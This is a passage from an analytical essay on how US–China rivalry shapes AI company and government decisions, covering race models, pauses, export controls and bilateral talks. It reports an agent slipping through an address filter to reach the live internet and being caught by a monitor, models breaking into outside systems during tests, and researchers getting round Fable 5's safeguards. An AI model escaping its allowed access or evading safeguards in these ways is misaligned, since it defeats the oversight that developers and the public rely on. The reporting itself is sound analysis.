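Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. In a single round, learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners, but over many rounds, such information also lets a team detect a rival breaking a tacit truce. Real AI development is closer to repeated rounds, so private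 models like Claude Mythos Preview probably make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

Roussel and colleagues model the two countries directly. Each state chooses between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races. A simplified version with evenly matched states shows how their argument works. Let victory be worth 1 and defeat 0, and let a catastrophe cost C:

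- If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5.
- If one races while the other pauses, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. That is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 2.3.
- If the other state races anyway, pausing means certain defeat and does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so racing is better whatever C is.

Two states that fear a catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as much as they want to win should be willing to pause together, but neither will pause alone. The full model includes a capability gap, and racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. A company that closes a national gap could therefore make a joint pause harder to reach. Two of the paper's contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's logic is sound, but its conclusion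 that a pause is becoming more likely depends on how much governments fear a catastrophe, and opinion polls are weak evidence of that.

### More companies, and open ones

Later models mostly confirm that more competitors mean more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they would on average be better off if nobody reached AGI. As discussed earlier, China's many developers make its frontier less dependent on any one company, but by this reasoning they also make the world somewhat less safe.

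Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The paper models three American-style labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so only the comparison is informative. Giving every lab five times the safety budget would lower the 75% only to 54%, because the labs would still be in a hurry. In September, six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race.

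In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. But if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow as much as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. Chinese companies come closer to this openness than American ones do. Moonshot gave away much of its lead over other Chinese developers by publishing Kimi K3's weights, but this did not reduce the leads that Anthropic and OpenAI hold by keeping their work private. Publishing weights also reveals less than publishing every finding, and it has dangers that Gan's model leaves out.

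### Whether race talk creates the race

Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, for the argument that race rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible AI. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, writing that the US–China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and in important respects remains one, and that many of its promoters stand to gain from it. He also fears it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

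Talk of a race would become self-fulfilling in steps. American officials would say that China is racing, restrict its access to chips and relax rules at home. Chinese officials would conclude that the United States wants to dominate China, and they would speed up their own work. American officials would then cite that work as proof that China is racing. In the models' terms, race talk raises e and makes both sides believe the prize is bigger.

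Some of the critics' evidence is good. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The evidence that such talk changes Chinese behaviour is thinner. One example is a single remark that Samm Sacks heard at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. Chan judges that American export controls sped up China's chip programme, but that is evidence about the effect of a policy, not of talk alone. The Transformer article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent.

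The usual reply is that China would race whatever the United States did. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post on LessWrong, observes that people who say this tend to argue about whether there is a race and assume the claims that would make racing wise, such as that winning would leave a country better off. A stronger reply is that the countries are competing on capabilities, whether or not anyone calls it a race. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, companies on both sides compete for the same customers, and Kimi K3 can attack a poorly defended network regardless of Beijing's plans for AGI.

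This reply is right about companies and justifies watching Chinese models closely. It does not show that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first, or that it would use AGI to dominate the world if it succeeded. Real competition also does not rule out cooperation. Chan, for example, wants the United States to keep its lead but also recommends that the two countries consider common safety protocols.

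American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017. Nine years later, Beijing still has not concentrated the country's compute on a single AGI project. This is evidence against the claim that China was already racing, and also against the prediction that talk of a race would lead it to start.

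## How national competition affects company decisions

Whatever Beijing intends, American companies often mention China when they explain what they do. Sometimes competition with China really caused the decision, and sometimes it is a respectable reason for something the company wanted to do anyway. Two questions help to tell these cases apart:

- Would the company have done the same if all its rivals were at home?
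- Did it decide before or after the foreign event that it cites?

Checking whether a decision came soon after a Chinese advance can rule out that advance as a cause but can hardly confirm it, because Chinese companies release strong models so often. Six Chinese models set national records on Epoch AI's index between July 2025 and July 2026, and 70% of the days in that period fell within 60 days after one of those releases. Most decisions by American companies would therefore have come soon after a Chinese advance even if nobody had been watching China. It also helps to ask whether the company gave up sales, since executives have less reason to invent a motive for giving up sales than for making them.

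### Safety rules with an exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model with "High" capability, which could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new kinds, also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, on four conditions:

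- It first confirms that the risks have really changed.
- It announces the adjustment publicly.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The exception was probably prompted by a worry about careless developers in general. It covers any developer, so it would apply to xAI as readily as to DeepSeek, and Anthropic had put a similar exception in its policy in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. The timing is also consistent with a worry about China, since the exception came 12 weeks after R1.

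The fourth condition alone would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 20, OpenAI could in principle drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer had the same exception, the least careful developer's safeguards would become the minimum for all of them. The third condition prevents this, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it.

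OpenAI had a possible reason to use the exception in July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that can attack a poorly defended network. OpenAI tightened its rules instead. The framework may not have allowed it to use the exception, because K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models and so did not change the risk very much. Still, OpenAI could have cited K3 as an excuse to relax its rules, but its August statement on its new safeguards mentions neither the exception nor any foreign rival.

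DeepSeek's December 2026 policy has a similar feature. It compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model already available, so each stronger release by Moonshot or Alibaba makes the next DeepSeek release easier to approve. The rivals whose releases affect this comparison are mostly Chinese.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training on its own if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

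Anthropic would have had the same reason to change its policy even if China had built no frontier models. In early 2026, the best Chinese model was nearly six months behind on Epoch's index, while OpenAI and Google were close enough to take the lead with a single release.

### Military work and access to models

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained the change by citing a global competition in AI, in which they thought democracies should lead.

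Google changed its principles 15 days after R1 came out, but a large company is unlikely to have rewritten them that fast. Its American rivals had moved towards military work well before then. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies that November, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril in December. Google was the last large developer with a promise that could keep it from winning defence contracts, which is enough to explain why it gave the promise up.

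Rivalry with China may still have affected company decisions indirectly. The Pentagon buys AI partly because it expects to face a Chinese army that has it. Those purchases give companies a reason to compete for military work, whatever they think of China.

Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to exclude Chinese-owned companies is much stronger evidence that national competition affects company decisions. Anthropic already refused to sell in China. It extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or through subsidiaries, by companies headquartered in China or another country Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to build competing models.

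Anthropic also restricts American competitors. In 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface, and it limited access for the coding company Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it. Those measures targeted direct competitors, whereas the ownership rule also covers companies that don't compete with Anthropic, such as a Singaporean shipping firm with a Chinese parent company. Anthropic has no such rule for the owners of its American customers. An executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's later complaints about fraudulent accounts show that the rule did not keep determined users out.

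### What companies tell the US government

Companies that lobby Washington have good reason to mention China, since US officials care about it. In March 2025, OpenAI advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. It argued that the United States would in effect lose the AI race if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American developers could not rely on fair use, the rule that permits some copying of copyrighted work. OpenAI had been making the fair-use argument since the New York Times sued it in December 2023, but competition with China was a new reason for it.

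Competition with China also leads companies to ask for very different policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China because the chips would help China catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic competes with the models that Chinese companies would train on them.

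OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American developers, disagreed over open-weight models in July 2026, just after Kimi K3 came out. OpenAI, which publishes some open-weight models, signed an open letter in favour of American ones. It has argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and that regulation should not drive innovation overseas. Anthropic, which publishes no open-weight models, did not sign. According to Willison, it published its own position three days later, in which Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, called for a crackdown on distillation, and denied ever having wanted a ban on open weights.

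Either company may be right about China. But if the companies cite the same event to support opposite policies, and each picks the policy that suits its business, the event explains how they word their requests better than why they make them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, suspects something worse, pointing to technology companies' history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

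### Pauses and restricted releases

If fear of China decided everything, American companies would not have slowed down in 2026, but they did so several times.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | 63 days until it released a model of similar strength | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Use of its top models on research computers for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, resumed case by case | The Hugging Face break-in |
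| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, by 18 August | Time to strengthen security and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Too little evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent had reached the live internet |

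OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to two discoveries within the company, the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability, and slowed Astra's development because its framework required it, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, so the delay after the first warning lasted less than four weeks.

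The new safeguards also require ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. If a monitor flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the work.

This system was put to use in September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached reviewers three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case for the run had assumed no access to the live internet. Customers could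 use ChatGPT as before.

China does not appear in any of these explanations. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* lists Chinese rivals, Anthropic and an expected stock market listing as reasons for OpenAI to hurry, but OpenAI slowed down despite all three. It had other motives besides caution. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The company was also short of compute. By September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

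The two training pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, were also too short for competition with China to matter much. The American frontier usually advances 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so stopping all progress there for 25 days would have set it back about one point. Kimi K3 was five points behind when it came out. Other American companies also kept working during the pauses, so the national frontier may not have slowed at all.

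Domestic competition is different because the three leading American developers release top models so close together that one of them could easily lose first place by pausing for a few weeks. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But Anthropic later suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, Qianlong reports, after its models broke into outside systems during tests.

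The length of a company's pause determines which rivals can overtake it. If Chinese companies are four to eight months behind and keep advancing at the same speed, they cannot overtake an American leader that stops for two weeks, but they could overtake one that stops for a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that the United States cannot pause because China will not is therefore a serious argument against a long pause by all American companies, but a poor one against the pauses that have happened.

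Competition between companies and between countries may be why company leaders ask for coordination at both levels. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier developers, by Willison's count, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder, the letter describes every company and every country as under pressure not to slow down alone. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. He also told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete. American companies that agreed to slow down might face antitrust challenges, so they would probably need the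 government's help even without a foreign rival.

Some people inside the companies blame domestic competition. Curi and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and attributed this to their race with each other, without invoking China.

OpenAI now distinguishes between commercial and national competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, while countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They want developers to agree on limits and, at each one, show that their safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary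 of the post, notes that OpenAI says its pause set it back competitively but does not specify the first limit.

Foreign competitors influenced the design of the Mythos Preview release more than that of any other cautious decision. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, giving up sales that OpenAI could pick up. This gave defenders a head start that would last only until Chinese open-weight models caught up. China's progress was therefore a reason to make security fixes quickly, but not to release the model sooner.

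The companies may soon face harder decisions about whether to release their models. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Employees' doubts are not company policy, but they show that not all the pressure inside these companies is to move faster.

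### Why Chinese companies publish weights

DeepSeek published its model weights before it became famous. In a July 2024 interview, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a closed model offers only a temporary advantage when the technology changes this fast, that a company's lasting asset is its team, and that publishing work earns respect and attracts talented people. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original ideas after years of following others. That last reason is national, but the others would also apply to a company competing for staff only with Chinese rivals such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

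In 2024 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued that a company with a leading model would have little reason to give it away, and that followers were the ones likely to do so. Moonshot changed its position in July 2025 and published the weights of Kimi K2. Between those dates, another Chinese company released R1, which brought it worldwide attention and many of the users Moonshot had been paying to attract. Baidu also stopped defending closed models in the months after R1.

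Licences became less restrictive at the same time. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. The licences for Qwen3 and R1, both from 2025, allow almost any use.

National rivalry probably matters more for Z.ai. The US government put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, and many foreign businesses would hesitate to send their data to any Chinese service. If a model's weights are published, these businesses can run it on their own computers, where the developer never sees the data. Publishing weights therefore helps Z.ai enter markets where customers distrust China. American developers have much less need to publish weights for this reason.

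*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, leaves open whether China's preference for open models is a strategy or an adaptation to scarce chips. The histories of Chinese AI companies suggest that competition among them mattered at least as much as either.

### Prices, stock listings and closing

Price competition is also mainly domestic. DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024 with its V2 model, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their prices within weeks. According to Luong, by January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. Luong attributes the low Chinese prices to domestic customers being less willing to pay for software, though foreigners may see them as an attack on American companies. The state also helps keep prices low by subsidising access to models, and Gansu,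 Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half.

Listed companies find it hard to keep prices low. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, and Z.ai listed there in the same month. Shareholders can now see each company's revenue and losses, and when a domestic rival overtakes it, as Z.ai's shareholders did when Kimi K3 appeared. An open-weight model earns less than a closed one of the same quality, because other companies can download it and sell access for less. But a young, unknown company might never have reached a listing without the attention that open models brought.

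Besides introducing stricter licences, some Chinese companies now keep more for themselves:

- Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but has kept larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, for its own cloud service.
- Moonshot published Kimi K2's weights on the day it announced the model. It waited 11 days with K3, and planned to wait 12 with K3.1 Pro while it sold access.

Moonshot has also raised its prices, and Shen reports that K3 cost more than other Chinese models. One would expect these steps from companies whose models have become good enough to charge for. They also fit Yang's 2024 argument, since Moonshot is no longer a follower at home. In the United States, Meta similarly began selling Muse Wonder through its own service after years of publishing Llama, so the turn towards closed models depends more on a company's position than on its nationality.

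### What Chinese developers say about general AI and safety

Liang and Yang have both described AGI as their goal. Liang did so before the US government treated DeepSeek as a threat, so American talk of a race cannot have given him the idea. Chinese developers have said less about the dangers, but some have addressed them. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in signing international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and that AI companies should warn the public about job losses.

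Foreign pressure may also have made the Chinese company Moonshot more careful. It limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Trump threatened to block Chinese models and foreign testers showed what K3 could do. The timing also fits a domestic reason, since China's security minister had warned about AI hacking in September.

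## How national competition affects government decisions

A company that loses ground to a rival can change its own products and prices. A government can also spend public money, forbid exports and negotiate with the rival's government. Its responses to a narrowing gap fall into four groups:

| Response | Reasoning | American example | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run faster | A country that keeps improving is hard to overtake | AI Action Plan | "AI Plus" programme |
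| Slow the rival | Every month the rival loses adds to the lead | Chip controls | Controls on rare-earth exports |
| Limit what leaves the country | A rival cannot use or copy what it cannot reach | The order on Claude Fable 5 | Review of Meta's purchase of Manus |
| Agree on limits | Some dangers threaten both countries | Talks with China | Talks with the United States |

These responses can conflict. In July 2025, the US government set out to have the world run on American AI. Less than a year later, it issued an order that cut every foreign customer off from the best American model.

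### Running faster

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, assumes that American companies will stay ahead if the government removes obstacles. It promises fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centres and power lines, and help for exporters who sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. It also encourages American companies to publish model weights, so that foreign developers have an alternative to Chinese models.

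Chan supports that last aim and suggests financial incentives for American companies, which have little commercial reason to give strong models away. Electricity may be the more urgent problem. Chan cites a forecast that American data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. Over the past four years, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

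The Chinese government's New Generation AI Development Plan, published in July 2017, aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan probably deserves less credit for China's present position than those dates suggest. It came out nearly three years before OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much large language models could do, and DeepSeek, which produced China's best-known breakthrough in 2025, the plan's target year, began inside a private hedge fund.

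China's AI Plus programme, launched in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models that are some months old, and having the world's best models would not guarantee meeting them, so a new American release gives Beijing little reason to change the programme. AI Plus also supports open release, for example by encouraging universities to give students credit for open-source work.

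Chinese planners show more urgency about chips than about models. Chan describes their effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls.

### Slowing the rival

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of American policy, attributes the chip controls of October 2022 to US officials' fears that China could misuse AI and that it would gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that such controls are enough on their own and proposes adding other measures, such as limits on access to finished models.

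China can also slow the United States by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. It suspended those controls until November 2026, while Washington eased some of its own on chips, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Both governments treat export controls partly as something to trade. This makes the controls less useful for slowing a rival, because either side may give them up in the next deal.

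Washington could also try to cut Chinese developers off from their American users, as Trump threatened to do in July. In a House report on Chinese open-weight models released on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two committees propose narrower restrictions. They would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open-weight models to replace them. They warn that removing Chinese models later would take years.

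Such a ban would not slow Chinese developers much, because they earn little when an American company downloads their weights for free. Security is a better reason for it, because a downloaded model could contain a hidden flaw. The government can write a ban into its contracts and check that contractors obey it. A general ban on downloading would be far harder to enforce, because anyone who already has the weights can copy them.

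### What the order on Claude Fable 5 required

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

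The US government's directive to suspend access also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check.

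The case for controlling Mythos 5 was stronger, because Anthropic itself calls it better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But only a few trusted partners had it.

Fear of China played some part in the U.S. order to control exports of Mythos. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the letter obtained by Reuters cites the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could use Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* mentions another report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source.

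### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation allows the department to require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground, the risk of diversion to Chinese spies, might justify refusing customers in China, but it is a poor reason for an order that also refuses customers in every other country. An American legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

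Both grounds also require access to a model to count as an "export", although users of Fable 5 never receive its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export.

The government's best reply is that access may amount to handing over part of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In the past, then, the mere possibility of copying has not been enough to make something an export.

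The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because Congress was already considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the department clearly had that power.

### How the order ended, and what it did to allies

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right, in its second letter, to reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

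The order therefore no longer applies, but it secured a lasting promise from Anthropic to give federal agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

Allies lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that businesses had to stop work halfway through tasks, and that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, but the possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

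Europe cannot repeat Galileo as easily with AI, because keeping up with the frontier requires a new and more expensive model every few months. Downloading Chinese weights is much cheaper. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI for this reason. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 16 days after Washington lifted the order, so those countries soon had a better Chinese model available. It is unclear how many customers switched.

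Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the US government should regulate AI at home instead. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent process first.

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days with a new model, according to Compliance Week (2026). If American developers delayed every release by 30 days under this framework and Chinese developers did not, Chinese models would appear a month closer to the frontier without having improved.

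### What China keeps at home

China has required developers to register generative AI services since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment, and their output must respect "core socialist values". These rules cover services offered to the public in China and did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing weights that foreigners could download. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could, with very few additions, turn the same rules into a check on what leaves the country.

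Beijing has acted more directly to keep people and companies in China. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents whose founders had moved it from China to Singapore. The review gave other founders reason to doubt that moving a head office abroad would put a company beyond Beijing's reach.

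A government has some reason to keep researchers at home while letting companies publish their best weights, though the two policies look inconsistent. An experienced researcher can help a foreign rival build its next several models, which is more than the rival gets from the published weights of one finished model.

### Which releases moved policy

The table shows how official acts fell around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 (20 January 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (16 July 2026).

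| Official act | Date | Distance from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | 5 days before R1 |
| Trump orders an AI action plan | 23 January 2025 | 3 days after R1 |
| Xi meets DeepSeek's founder and other executives | 17 February 2025 | 28 days after R1 |
| White House publishes the AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | 184 days after R1 |
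| White House memorandum on distillation | 23 April 2026 | 84 days before K3 |
| Order on Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 34 days before K3 |
| British and American testers report on K3 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days after K3 |
| United States and China agree on an AI incident channel | 25 September 2026 | 71 days after K3 |
| US rule on rented chips takes effect | 19 November 2026 | 126 days after K3 |
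| House report on Chinese open-weight models | 20 November 2026 | 127 days after K3 |

A government decision that follows a model release may have nothing to do with it. Trump ordered the action plan three days after R1 came out, but that was four days before stocks fell in response to the release, and he had promised during the election campaign to replace Biden's AI policy. If Moonshot had announced K3 on 11 June, many people would have taken the next day's order on Fable 5 as a response to it.

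Xi's meeting with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, may have been a response to the success of the company's R1 model, since few Chinese officials would have included him in such a meeting a year earlier. But China's premier had already invited Liang to a meeting with experts on the day R1 came out, so the government had noticed DeepSeek before the rest of the world did.

The testers' report was certainly a response to K3, because K3 was its subject. Trump and Bessent threatened action against Chinese models within a week of the release, almost certainly in response to it too. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that K3 left officials with three questions: how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Officials were already discussing the first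 and third before K3. The release made this existing debate more urgent, but there is little sign that it changed the government's direction.

The release that most affected policy was probably an American one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026) reports that US officials later cited the danger the model might pose when they said they would explore a regular channel with China on AI. Their stated reason is better evidence that the release influenced them than the timing is, although officials can also pick a convenient explanation.

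### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they discussed what Trump called "standard guardrails". Bessent then announced a protocol on best practices, meant to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an AI dialogue between their governments (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

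In Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold the next round of talks by November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but they could not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" wherever Beijing writes "AI". The difference has a trivial cause, Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but the two terms suggest talks about rather different things.

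In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement about the use of nuclear weapons. The new one would cover far more decisions but would be harder to apply, because the drones both armies are developing may have to act after losing contact with their operators.

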